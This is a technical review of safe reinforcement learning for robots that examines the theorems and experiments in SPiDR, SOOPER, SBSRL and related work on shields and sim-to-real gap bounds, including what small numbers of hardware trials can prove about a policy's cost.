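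The hardware experiments used the race car, whose controller chose a new action 60 times a second. Both the motors and the cameras that tracked the car responded with a delay. The initial policy came from a simulator. Over five runs with different seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward, and the measured cost, averaged over the runs, stayed within the budget throughout. Individual runs may have exceeded it.

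The researchers then repeated the experiment, again with five seeds, using a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. SOOPER improved on this policy too and again met the constraint. These trials are good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but they don't settle the question about Theorem 1, because a large penalty or a policy that rarely takes repeated risks can hide the flaw in the switching rule.

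### Shields and an intermediate test environment

SOOPER's switching rule is a kind of shield, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. With a complete formal model of the environment, engineers can compute a shield exactly before training starts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small grid worlds, such as a slippery path beside lava. Nobody has such a model for a physical robot and its surroundings, so a robot's shield usually has to be learned.

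*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) trains a shield in simulation and adds an intermediate "Lab" stage before deployment, in a realistic but controlled setting like a test track for autonomous cars. In the first stage, the method trains a performance policy and a backup policy together in many randomized rooms. The backup policy chooses all the actions at first, and the shield is used more as it becomes reliable. In the Lab, the method adapts the robot's behavior to a particular kind of building, with the shield active.

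This shield looks at the worst moment of a run instead of adding up costs. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative in safe states and zero or more in a failure, for example minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. The backup policy's safety value is

Q_b(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · max{g(s), min Q_b(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the next action a′. During training, γ rises towards 1, and Q_b then approaches the highest value that g will reach if the robot takes action a and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the distances to the nearest obstacle will be 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 m, the value is −0.3. With a threshold of −0.4, meaning a required clearance of 40 cm, the backup policy would override the action. Near misses are informative too, so the program can train the shield without waiting for collisions.

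Compared with earlier learned shields, Hsu and colleagues report up to 77% fewer safety violations during Lab training and up to 38% fewer in later tests. But violations still occurred. A neural network estimates the safety value without SOOPER's allowance for model error, and there is no proven limit on the harm done in the Lab.

The guarantee comes at the end of Lab training, from a statistical method called PAC-Bayes. It applies to a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one to follow. P₀ is the distribution after simulation and P is the distribution after the Lab. A run scores its task reward, between 0 and 1, if the robot never enters a failure state, and 0 if it does. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N Lab environments,

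expected score in new environments ≥ average score in the Lab − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far Lab training has moved the distribution. A larger KL lowers the guaranteed score because a distribution that has moved far may have adapted to the quirks of the Lab rooms. With an average Lab score of 0.90, δ = 0.01 and a KL of 5, the guaranteed score is 0.82 for 1,000 environments, 0.65 for 100 and 0.14 for 10. Hsu and colleagues state that a reasonably tight bound requires at least a few hundred Lab environments. Adding the shield improved their bounds by 40%.

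Unlike Theorem 4.2 in *SPiDR*, this result covers performance as well as safety, and it needs no estimate of the sim-to-real gap. Its central assumption is that the real environments come from the same distribution as the Lab environments. Hsu and colleagues used simulated rooms as their Lab because hundreds of real ones would have been expensive. Real rooms don't come from that simulated distribution, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold on hardware. Hsu and colleagues also ran the policies on a four-legged robot that navigated real indoor spaces by camera, and they report strong performance there, consistent with the bound.

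More recent trials suggest that shields can prevent accidents without making a robot less useful. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a wheeled robot in a real indoor space. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with a shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without one. Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. *SafeLoop* (2026) trained a program in simulation to decide when a two-armed robot should back up to an earlier safe position. Used unchanged on three real tasks, with 25 runs each, the program cut hazards by about 78% and did not change the success rate. The part of the shield that recognizes danger needed labeled images from the real world, so the shield was not developed entirely in simulation.

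### Checking the whole policy against sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also starts from a safe policy and improves it on the real system, but no fallback takes over during a run. Before each episode, its algorithm, SBSRL, looks for a policy that would stay safe throughout the episode under all M randomly drawn models of the dynamics. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the real dynamics, and a slightly tightened budget covers the remaining difference. As real data narrow the range of plausible models, SBSRL adjusts its models to stay within that range.

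Theorem 1 of that paper guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs is safe. Because the check covers the whole policy before the run begins, this result avoids the difficulty with SOOPER's switching rule. However, the policy has to be safe on its own, so SBSRL can't try a half-trained network and rely on a fallback policy to take over.

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, true dynamics within a known distance of an initial model, and at least one policy that meets the budget with some margin under every initially plausible model. The last condition plays the same role as SOOPER's safe fallback. Under two more smoothness conditions, a second theorem shows that the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. "Optimal" here means best among a set that excludes some policies near the edge of the budget and any that the algorithm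 can't reach from the initial safe policies by gradual changes that stay safe throughout.

The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of components in the state. It also depends on how complex the dynamics are and how close a match the proof has to find. Fairly mild values would be a complexity limit B of 1 and a small-ball exponent of 2, where the exponent measures how rarely a random model comes close enough. With those values and a 5% chance of failure, a state with 4 components needs about 66,000 models. The race car's state has 45 components, because it includes the last five measurements to compensate for delays, and needs about 10⁴⁹ models. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

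In two simulated tasks that matched the theory's setup, SBSRL met its budget in every episode, but a version that checked only the average model did not. The trial on the real race car used an ensemble of neural networks and three seeds. With SBSRL, the car stayed safe and improved on its initial policy, while checking only the average estimate led to higher costs during training. The researchers had first fitted the model to recorded real runs, so this trial doesn't show that a policy from simulation alone would have been a safe enough start.

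SOOPER and SBSRL limit average cost, so neither directly caps the chance of a collision, whereas Mestres and colleagues' method can. SOOPER and SBSRL also need someone to reset the robot after each run, as does Dejavu.

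## Whether a simulator can measure its own error

Dejavu, SOOPER and SBSRL learn about the real robot by running it, whereas SPiDR learns only from simulators. SPiDR's Theorem 4.2 guarantees safety if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap between simulation and reality, but the training program computes the penalty from how much the simulators' predictions differ. Tangri and Calliess therefore describe SPiDR's guarantees as holding "with respect to the assumed uncertainty set", meaning the range of physics that engineers chose to simulate.

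In Appendix C of their paper, As and colleagues prove that the variance of the simulators' predictions bounds the true gap if the real system meets certain conditions.

### What the proof assumes

The proof compares everything with the average simulator, which draws its physical parameters at random and then predicts one step. Let v(s, a) be the total variance of n such predictions for state s and action a. The proof makes three assumptions:

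1. At every state and action, the real dynamics are within ε of the average simulator, and so is each individual simulator.
2. No two states are more than a distance D_max apart.
3. At every state and action, the n predictions lie on average at least a distance h from their mean.

Assumption 1 measures closeness by the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. In the two-action example with a simulator error of 0.1, ε is about 0.02. But the divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state to which the average simulator gives zero probability. It is also large for deterministic simulators, which predict exactly one next state. Three equally likely simulators that predict different next states each diverge from their average by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the physical parameters vary continuously, the divergence is usually infinite. The simulators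 therefore need some random noise for this assumption to hold.

Assumption 3 requires a minimum spread in the predictions because variance is a squared distance. If the spread falls to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth, so a penalty weight λ that is right for the larger spread gives a penalty ten times too small for the smaller one. The minimum limits how much too small the penalty can be.

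The simulators normally agree on a parked car's next state. If they agree exactly, assumption 3 fails. If they differ by at least h, the theorem requires a penalty of at least 2γ · L_C · h at every step, even while the car is parked. With γ = 0.99 and L_C = 1 per meter, the discounted total is at least 198h, so h must be below about half a millimeter for any policy to meet a budget of 0.1. The parked car may need no penalty, but the theorem can't show this.

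### Theorem C.8

Under these assumptions, Theorem C.8 states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

largest D(s, a) ≤ C₁ · v(s, a) + C₂ · ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The left-hand side is the Wasserstein distance between the real system and the worst simulator in the range. The proof gives C₁ = 2/h and C₂ = (4/3) · D_max + 2h. (The theorem's list of the quantities that the constants depend on leaves out h.)

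The proof goes through the mean of the n predictions:

1. The distance between a simulator and reality is at most the average distance from the simulator's next state to this mean, plus the average distance from the real next state to it.
2. By assumption 1, both averages are close to the average simulator's own spread, and a correction involving ε covers the difference.
3. The n predictions give an estimate of that spread, with an error that shrinks as n grows.
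4. Assumption 3 converts the spread into a variance.

The last two terms of the bound are sampling error, which we can make as small as we like with a larger ensemble. The mismatch term C₂ · ε stays the same, because more simulated samples give a more precise estimate of the average simulator without bringing it closer to the real robot. Engineers have to assume a value for ε or estimate it from real data.

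The mismatch term can also make the theorem useless. Two distributions can be at most D_max apart, but C₂ · ε alone exceeds D_max once ε reaches 0.75. The three deterministic simulators above have an ε of at least 1.1.

Engineers who knew ε could bound the gap without an ensemble. Under assumption 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to D_max · √(2ε). In the two-action example, where the states are at most 2 apart, this limit is 0.42. Theorem C.8 gives about 1.1 at the starting state, even with an infinitely large ensemble. The true distance is 0.1. The theorem does better at states where the predictions are tightly bunched, because C₁ · v is then small, and the ensemble helps by identifying those states.

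### From one state to a whole run

Theorem C.8 applies to one state-action pair at a time, because its proof relies on a lemma about samples from a single distribution. Its wording, "for any (s, a)", could be read as covering all pairs at once. With α = 0.05, the bound could fail at 50 out of every 1,000 pairs, whereas Theorem 4.2 requires a large enough penalty at every pair.

For a finite number of pairs, the repair increases the sampling terms modestly, because they depend on α only through ln(1/α). Dividing α among a million pairs raises this logarithm from 3 to about 17. A robot with continuous states has infinitely many pairs, so the proof would also need to show that neither the variance nor the gap changes much between neighboring states.

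Theorem 4.2 holds under a weaker condition than the one stated, because only the total penalty along the policy's path has to be large enough. A few scattered shortfalls in the penalty would do little harm if they were unrelated to the policy's actions. But the published algorithm draws its ensemble once, before training the policy against it, so training may favor actions on which the ensemble's members agree by chance. Engineers can check for this after training by recomputing the penalty with a fresh ensemble.

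The constants C₃ and C₄ also depend on the number of possible next states, S. If we round each of four state components to one of ten values, S is 10,000. By the proof's formula, the ensemble then needs more than 500,000 members before the sampling error falls below D_max and the bound becomes informative. As and colleagues found that eight members were enough to keep policies safe in practice. For continuous states, S is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

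This problem looks easier to fix than the mismatch term. The proof only has to estimate the average of a bounded number, the distance from a prediction to the mean, and standard results for such averages don't involve S. A similar restriction appears in other work. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which trains a controller for a cart and pole, reports that, as far as is known, all bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomization need at least a finite set of actions. Lemma 4.1 in *SPiDR* has no such restriction, but it contains the unknown distance to reality.

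### Yes-or-no costs

A yes-or-no cost, such as 1 for leaving the arena and 0 for staying inside, has a finite L_C only if the jump from 0 to 1 is replaced with a steep ramp, which makes L_C very large.

If the ramp is 1 cm wide, L_C is at least 100 per meter. A simulator that misplaces the car by 1 mm per step then needs a penalty of about 0.1 per step, which adds up to about 10 over a run with γ = 0.99. Because L_C is a single number for the whole state space, the car incurs this penalty even in the middle of an empty floor. A 10 cm ramp reduces the total to about 1, but the car has to stay farther from the edge.

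Total variation distance avoids the problem because it bounds the difference in expected cost without any continuity assumption. However, it treats small errors like large ones when the dynamics are deterministic. Noise in the dynamics reduces this drawback. If the car's next position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 3 cm error gives a total variation distance of 0.12 instead of 1.

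### Simulators that agree and are wrong

Suppose every simulator predicts that the car will stop at 2.00 m, the real car always stops at 2.03 m, and there is an obstacle at 2.02 m. The variance across simulators is 0, so the penalty is 0 for every value of λ, and the real car hits the obstacle. Theorem C.8 excludes this case by assuming a minimum spread. Engineers could create that spread by adding the same noise to every simulator, but the noise would contain no information about the 3 cm error.

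The same difficulty arises outside robotics. Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When precision exceeds fidelity*, point out that an error shared by all models shifts their average, but the spread between the models does not reveal this shift. They estimated the mass of a black hole using several models with the same simplified description of the surrounding gas. With low-resolution data, they found that this simplification raised the estimate by 22% to 66% in the three models that also had to infer the distribution of stars from the same data. They measured the bias by fitting a more flexible description of the gas to the telescope observations, so they too needed real data.

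Disagreement between learned models can even fall as their error grows. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of three models on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. A change in lighting, which left the physics unchanged, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. They traced this to the models largely ignoring how the block responded to being pushed, which left the ensemble unable to detect a change in that response. They don't expect a more diverse ensemble to help. Comparing the predictions with what happened next revealed the problem, but only after the robot had acted.

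If engineers had randomized the friction, SPiDR's simulators would disagree about how far the block slides on a slippery floor. The ensemble can miss errors caused by anything the engineers did not randomize. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, gives a simple example of the same failure, in which an ensemble fits a curve badly in one region, but its members agree there, and the method counts most of the error as noise.

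Disagreement can also show where the errors are largest without showing how large they are. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a published ensemble that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one ensemble standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Much of the shortfall arose because the program fed every member the same averaged prediction, so the spread didn't grow as errors accumulated. SPiDR avoids this by predicting only one step ahead, but in the ensemble Singh examined, the spread was too small even at one step.

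Multiplying the spread by a suitable factor can correct its size, and in SPiDR that factor is λ. Singh fitted the factors to recorded runs of the robot, but SPiDR's users have no such runs before the first deployment.

### How much λ matters in the two-action example

The two-action example shows what happens when λ is wrong. As before, the simulators' error is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the budget is 5.4. All the simulators are identical, so the variance comes entirely from chance in whether an action leads to the costly state at position 1 or the harmless state at position 2. For action A, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For action B, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The simulators are equally wrong about both actions, but B, the safer one, gets a slightly larger penalty.

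With a variance penalty, A counts for 5.4 + 0.24λ against the budget in training, and B counts for 4.5 + 0.25λ. The policy can choose between them at random. Since A has the higher reward, training produces a policy that chooses A as often as the budget allows.

| λ | Training cost of A | Training cost of B | How often training chooses A | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 4.50 | 100% | 6.30 |
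| 2 | 5.88 | 5.00 | 45% | 5.81 |
| 3 | 6.12 | 5.25 | 17% | 5.56 |
| 3.6 | 6.26 | 5.40 | 0% | 5.40 |
| 3.75 | 6.30 | 5.44 | No feasible policy | – |

Only λ = 3.6 selects the safe policy, which is to take B every time. Smaller values allow unsafe mixtures, and larger ones leave no feasible policy. At 3.6, the penalty on A is 0.864, below the 0.9 that Theorem 4.2 requires. Meeting that requirement for both actions takes λ = 3.75, which is too large for any policy to stay within the budget. The constants in Theorem C.8 don't help find the right value, because they give a λ of about 40 at the starting state.

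The variances don't show how wrong the simulators are, either. In the original version of the example, the error was 0.05, the budget was 4.95, and the variances were 0.2475 and 0.25. Those variances are almost the same as with twice the error, but the right λ is different, at 1.8, so all the information about the size of the error has to come from λ.

This example is barely feasible, because the only safe policy uses the whole budget, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. If we raise the budget from 5.4 to 5.8, any λ from about 3.7 to 5.2 gives a safe policy. As and colleagues found similar leeway in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. A λ of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strengths they tried, with some loss of reward.

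### Evidence that the variance is large enough

As and colleagues also checked the penalty directly in six sim-to-sim tasks. They measured how much a trained policy's cost differed between the training simulators and the stand-in for the real system, and compared this difference with λ times the average variance along the policy's path. The scaled variance was larger in all six tasks, though only narrowly in HumanoidWalk, where a simulated humanoid has to walk without exceeding its joint limits. (Their formula compares a per-step average with a difference in total cost. If they computed it literally, the true margins are wider.)

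In these tasks, all the training simulators share some errors. Every training simulator of a four-legged robot had the same floor friction, for example, while the stand-in's friction was lower by up to 0.95. In the race car task, only the stand-in modeled tire forces. The penalty was still large enough, probably because errors of different kinds tend to matter in the same situations. If simulators differ only in motor strength, their predictions differ most when the motors work hard, which is also when a slippery floor causes the most trouble.

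This check is more relevant to the policy being tested than Theorem C.8 is, because safety depends on the total cost and not on the distance at each state. But the check requires the policy's cost in the stand-in, so on a real robot engineers could make the same comparison only after running the policy. The six tasks are therefore good evidence that disagreement can work as a penalty, but they can't confirm that a given λ is large enough for a new machine.

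### Bounding the gap from known structure

Engineers sometimes know enough about a system to bound the gap without relying on disagreement. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. It compares the two at a grid of states, fits a function that lies above the observed differences, and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. The result applies to a continuous region of states, but the set of possible commands must be finite. The confidence calculation seems to share a weakness with Theorem C.8, since it bounds the sampling error at one grid point and then treats the bound as holding at all of them.

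These safety guarantees depend on the assumption that the detailed simulator is close to reality. To bound the gap to a real robot in the same way, engineers would have to test the robot throughout its range of states, including the dangerous ones.

An earlier method restricts the policy so that engineers need to know less about the system. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) places a buffer zone next to the unsafe region and forces the neural network to be affine there, meaning its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. This makes it easy to verify that the policy pushes the robot away from the unsafe region everywhere in the buffer. Instead of a full model, the proof uses a numerical estimate of how far the dynamics depart from an affine function within the buffer. If the proof's conditions hold, the robot never violates the safety limit. However, the system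 has to be deterministic, and the robot's actions must directly affect the quantity being limited, as when a robot that controls its speed has a limit on its position. The paper tests the method only in simulation, on a pendulum and a robot arm.

In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) prove a zero-shot result for systems in which one part drives another but isn't affected by it. A four-rotor drone is an example, because its tilt determines its sideways acceleration, but its position doesn't affect how it tilts. They train the policy on a simplified model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller tracks the commands, and its tracking error causes the gap between the simplified model and the full system.

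Besides this one-way structure, the proof assumes that:

- the simplified model is exact whenever the actual tilt equals the commanded tilt;
- at each step, the expected tracking error is at most ρ times the previous error plus β times the change in the command, where ρ is less than 1;
- the commands change by at most M in total over the run;
- both systems start from the same distribution of positions and speeds;
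- a tilt error of one unit changes the distribution of the next position and speed by at most L in total variation distance.

In training, the expected number of unsafe steps must be at most δ, so the chance of any violation in the simplified model is also at most δ. On the full system, the theorem gives

Pr(no violation during the run) ≥ 1 − δ − L · (e₀ + β · M)/(1 − ρ),

where e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start. The proof multiplies the tracking error at each step by L and adds up the results. Old errors shrink by a factor of ρ per step, which gives the 1/(1 − ρ). The theorem limits the chance of any violation, which suits a yes-or-no cost, and total variation distance makes a Lipschitz cost unnecessary.

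To see how demanding the bound is, suppose that random disturbances of about 0.1 m/s affect the speed of the drone in the paper's experiment at each step, which makes L about 2 per radian. With δ = 0.025, ρ = 0.5, β = 0.1 and e₀ = 0, the drone is safe with a probability of at least 93.5% if the commanded tilt changes by a total of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If the tilt changes by a total of 1 radian, the guarantee drops to 57.5%.

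Rabiei and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to reach a goal on the boundary of the safe region. They tried tracking controllers of varying quality, each from 100 starting states. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow and weakly damped. As described, the drone has no random disturbances, so any tracking error gives a total variation distance of 1 and no finite L exists. The experiment supports the idea that better tracking preserves safety, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

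The theorem covers errors from slow tracking but not errors in the model of how tilt moves the drone, such as omitted air resistance or wind. Its advantage over a disagreement penalty is that engineers can measure part of the gap before the learned policy controls the real drone. They could mount the drone on a test stand, send it tilt commands and estimate ρ and β.

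## What the experiments show

Engineers can measure parts of the sim-to-real gap on a test stand, but they have to run a policy to learn whether it stays within its budget. As and colleagues ran SPiDR on the race car and the Unitree Go1. They trained every policy in simulation and changed nothing during the real runs, whereas Wendl and colleagues' learner kept improving as the car drove. For each method, they trained five policies with different random seeds, ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1, and averaged the costs. However, they used runs on the same robots when choosing the penalty weight λ.

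### The race car

A motion-capture system tracks the car. The obstacles are tires (As et al., project page). Policies from ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real car, whereas SPiDR's policies stayed within it. Lemma 4.1 allows for this difference.

SPiDR's policies also earned more reward on the real car. The car earns a bonus for every step it spends near the goal, so overshooting lowers its reward. The policies from ordinary domain randomization often overshot, and SPiDR's slower ones didn't. Caution won't increase reward on every task, and one that rewarded fast laps might well favor the less cautious policy.

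Training in simulation with a smaller budget and no penalty lowered the real cost, but the car still exceeded its actual budget. This happened with a budget of 7.5 and with the budget of 0 mentioned earlier. The result at 7.5 is the better evidence, because the solver never met the budget of 0 even in training. However, As and colleagues tried only these two reduced budgets, compared with four positive values of λ, and a budget between 0 and 7.5 might have worked.

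### The Unitree Go1

The four-legged robot had to follow randomly chosen commands to walk forward or backward, step sideways and turn. Each command lasted 1,000 control steps and was followed by roughly the opposite command for another 1,000. Every policy got the same sequences of commands. A control step received a cost of 1 if any joint had passed 75% of its limit in either direction.

As with the car, SPiDR met the budget on the real robot, while ordinary domain randomization met it only in simulation. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware, and As and colleagues noticed no decline in how well the robot walked with SPiDR.

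The Go1 experiment was run twice with different learning algorithms. The first round used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience, and the second used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh runs and is common in robotics. The results were the same, so SPiDR's success is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one algorithm, although both rounds used the same robot and the same kind of simulator.

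RAMU, the method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, did much worse. Its policies followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial without a fall. The comparison is uneven because RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, whereas SPiDR trained across many randomized ones. As and colleagues believe the lack of randomization is the main reason RAMU failed. They note that engineers could combine the two methods but did not test the combination. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization walked about as well as SPiDR's, so it was probably randomization that kept the robot from falling and the penalty that kept its joints within their limits.

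### Six sim-to-sim tasks

Simulated tests allow many more runs than hardware tests, and they let researchers choose the training simulator's errors. In each of these six tasks, the simulator that stood in for the real system differed from the training simulators in some factor that never varied during training.

| Task | A step has a cost when | What differs only in the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| CartpoleSwingup | the cart leaves its permitted range | pole length |
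| WalkerWalk | a joint moves too fast | torso length |
| QuadrupedRun | a joint passes its angle limit | torso density, floor friction, strength of the turning motors |
| HumanoidWalk | a joint passes its angle limit | floor friction, strength of the knee motors |
| PointGoal2 | the robot hits a vase, sets one moving or enters a hazard zone | mass, damping |
| RaceCar | the car hits an obstacle or leaves the arena | tire forces, detailed motor behavior |

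SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks. Ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, which come from an established benchmark, but in RaceCar only SPiDR was safe. RaceCar is the most realistic test because its training simulator has the wrong equations, not just wrong parameter values. The scaled variance exceeded the measured gap in cost in every task.

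In the other five tasks, the stand-in's parameters vary at random within a range, so the reported cost is an average over many slightly different robots. A policy could meet the budget on average but exceed it for, say, the longest pole, and an engineer with one robot needs to know the cost for that robot.

SPiDR's theorem doesn't limit the loss of reward, so the tests are the only evidence of how large that loss is. In these tests, As and colleagues compared each policy with the best performance achievable in the stand-in. They list HumanoidWalk, QuadrupedRun, WalkerWalk and RaceCar as tasks where SPiDR came close to that best performance, but not CartpoleSwingup or PointGoal2. Some loss in CartpoleSwingup would be unsurprising, because the pole can't reach the upright position without passing through the states where the simulators disagree most.

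The experiments also tested ensembles of 1 to 128 members in the three walking and running tasks. With 8 or more, the cost stayed within budget in all three tasks, and adding more members had little effect on reward. The definition of the variance helps explain why small ensembles are less reliable. With n members, the average penalty is (n − 1)/n of its value for a very large ensemble, which is 0% for one member, 50% for two, 75% for four and 88% for eight. A single member therefore gives ordinary domain randomization, and two members need about twice the λ for the same average penalty.

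The RaceCar throttle test described earlier showed that wider randomization was no substitute for the penalty. As and colleagues tried four throttle ranges with the same midpoint, so each wider range added slow cars as well as fast ones, and the budget applied only to the average cost across all the cars. The researchers accept that wider ranges can improve safety on some tasks, but argue that pessimism, such as SPiDR's penalty, is necessary when safety must be ensured.

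SauteRL, a stricter solver, aims to keep each run within budget, not just the average. It adds up the cost during each run and lowers the reward once the total passes the budget. On a pole-balancing task, its policies still exceeded the budget in the stand-in when trained without SPiDR's penalty, but met it when the penalty was large enough.

Another experiment tested SPiDR when the policy can't observe the robot's full state. The policy for CartpoleSwingup saw only small grayscale images, while the training program computed the penalty from the exact simulated state. The policy met its budget, and training took 33 minutes instead of 30. SPiDR therefore needs the full state only in simulation, where it is always available.

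### A drone among virtual obstacles

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a policy to fly a four-rotor drone between cylindrical obstacles. They transferred it unchanged, first to Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and then to a real drone.

Their constraint limits a smooth approximation of the highest cost at any step of a flight, instead of the total cost. The cost at each step rises as the drone approaches an obstacle, but a brief collision can have little effect on the total. In pairs of flights where only one had a collision, their measure was higher for the flight with the collision 99.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a cumulative cost.

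In 100 flights in the training simulator, the drone's deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 0.1 mm. In Gazebo, the average was 18.8 mm and the worst was 97.1 mm. Tan and colleagues suggest training with obstacles enlarged by a corresponding margin. A margin of 97.1 mm would just cover the worst of the 100 Gazebo flights, but a new flight would still have about a 1% chance of going deeper.

When a tenth of the test cases were repeated on the real drone, it made no incursions. Ten flights without an incursion are compatible with a true incursion rate of up to 26%. The real flights may not have been much safer than those in Gazebo, since the constraint measure averaged 0.84 on the real drone and 0.86 in Gazebo. On a separate real course with twelve legs, the drone reached every goal but entered an obstacle by up to 8 cm on one leg.

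The training limit for this measure was 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of about 26 cm, while 0.84 corresponds to about 4 cm. Even in the training simulator, the average was 0.57 over 10,240 test flights. These flights were harder than the training flights because an obstacle always blocked the direct route. The policy still avoided collisions in 99.56% of them, but without keeping the intended clearance.

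The paper's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, training keeps returning to policies that come as close as we like to meeting the constraint. It doesn't show that the final policy is one of them, and it has no term for the difference between the simulator and reality, so it doesn't cover the real drone.

### A humanoid and a small drone

Mestres and colleagues tested their method on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They start from a limit on the probability of any violation:

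Pr(the robot stays in the safe set for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone. For squatting, the safe set requires the humanoid's base to stay at least 40 cm above the floor. The drone has to stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle and from the edge of its arena.

Proposition 2 in their paper concerns K successive training updates. If the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − K·δ̄, every policy during training satisfies

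Pr(the robot stays in the safe set for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − c̄.

δ̄ is the chance of a bad estimate at each update, and c̄ allows for bias and sampling error in the estimates. With δ = 0.1 and c̄ = 0.05, for example, every policy would have at least an 85% chance of a run without a safety violation. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards the same level.

These probabilities refer to the training simulator, and c̄ does not account for errors in its physics. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the proposition still holds in simulation but may not hold for the real robot. To cover the real robot, the proof would need a term for the sim-to-real gap, like the one in Lemma 4.1.

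The theory also requires far more data than the researchers used. The drone's policy has more than 130,000 weights, and training took about 4,000 updates. If each component of the estimated gradient can be as large as 1, the formula requires more than 2.5 billion runs per update for 95% confidence over the whole of training and a sampling error of 0.05. The training program used 8,192 simulated drones, each flying for about a quarter of a second per update.

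Training directly on the probability of a violation tended to stall, perhaps because a yes-or-no result for a whole run gives the learner so little to work with. Mestres and colleagues instead limited a discounted total cost that rises with the time spent in unsafe states. Their Proposition 4 converts this limit into a probability:

Pr(any violation during the run) ≤ δ · κ,

where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the steps of the run. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the original limit holds. But with their discount factor of γ = 0.99, κ is about 30 for the humanoid's 500 steps and 2,300 for the drone's 1,000. The probability of a violation is then "at most" 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone, which rules out nothing. The bound is this weak because discounting makes a late violation almost free. The paper gives a remedy, which is to divide the allowance δ by κ in training, at the price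 of a much stricter constraint.

In simulation, the policies broke the safety limits much less often than policies trained with standard PPO, and earned similar reward. Mestres and colleagues report that, on hardware, the whole-body skills transferred to the humanoid without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed in its arena. They don't give the number of trials, so we can't estimate a violation rate.

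### What five or ten runs can establish

SPiDR's trials do have counts, so we can work out how much they prove about one policy. Suppose we scale the cost of a run to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest possible cost. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, we can say with 95% confidence that

expected cost ≤ average cost over n independent runs + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

| Runs | Margin above the measured average | Upper limit if every run had zero cost |
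|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column uses a sharper calculation that applies only to clean runs. Even with this calculation, ten clean runs show only that the expected cost is below 26% of the maximum, while the budget in Dejavu's running task was 5%. Scaling the car's cost in the same way would first require an upper limit on the car's speed, because the cost includes kinetic energy.

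Pooling the five seeds gives 25 runs on the car and 50 on the Go1, but the smaller margins then apply to the average of five policies, one of which could be over budget. Tangri and Calliess distinguish a training procedure from an individual policy, and the pooled runs are evidence about the procedure. An engineer deploying one of the five policies has only that policy's five runs on the car or ten on the Go1.

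The comparison between SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization is more convincing than the absolute result. The same difference appeared on two very different robots, with two learning algorithms on one of them, and in all six sim-to-sim tasks, which would be unlikely if the penalty had no effect.

Real trials can also show that a guarantee doesn't hold. If a policy's true expected cost exceeds the budget, at least one condition of Theorem 4.2 must have failed, most likely because the penalty was smaller than the true gap. One crash doesn't show that the expected cost is over budget, because the budget allows occasional crashes. The measured average has to exceed the budget by a margin, which is again 0.39 for ten runs.

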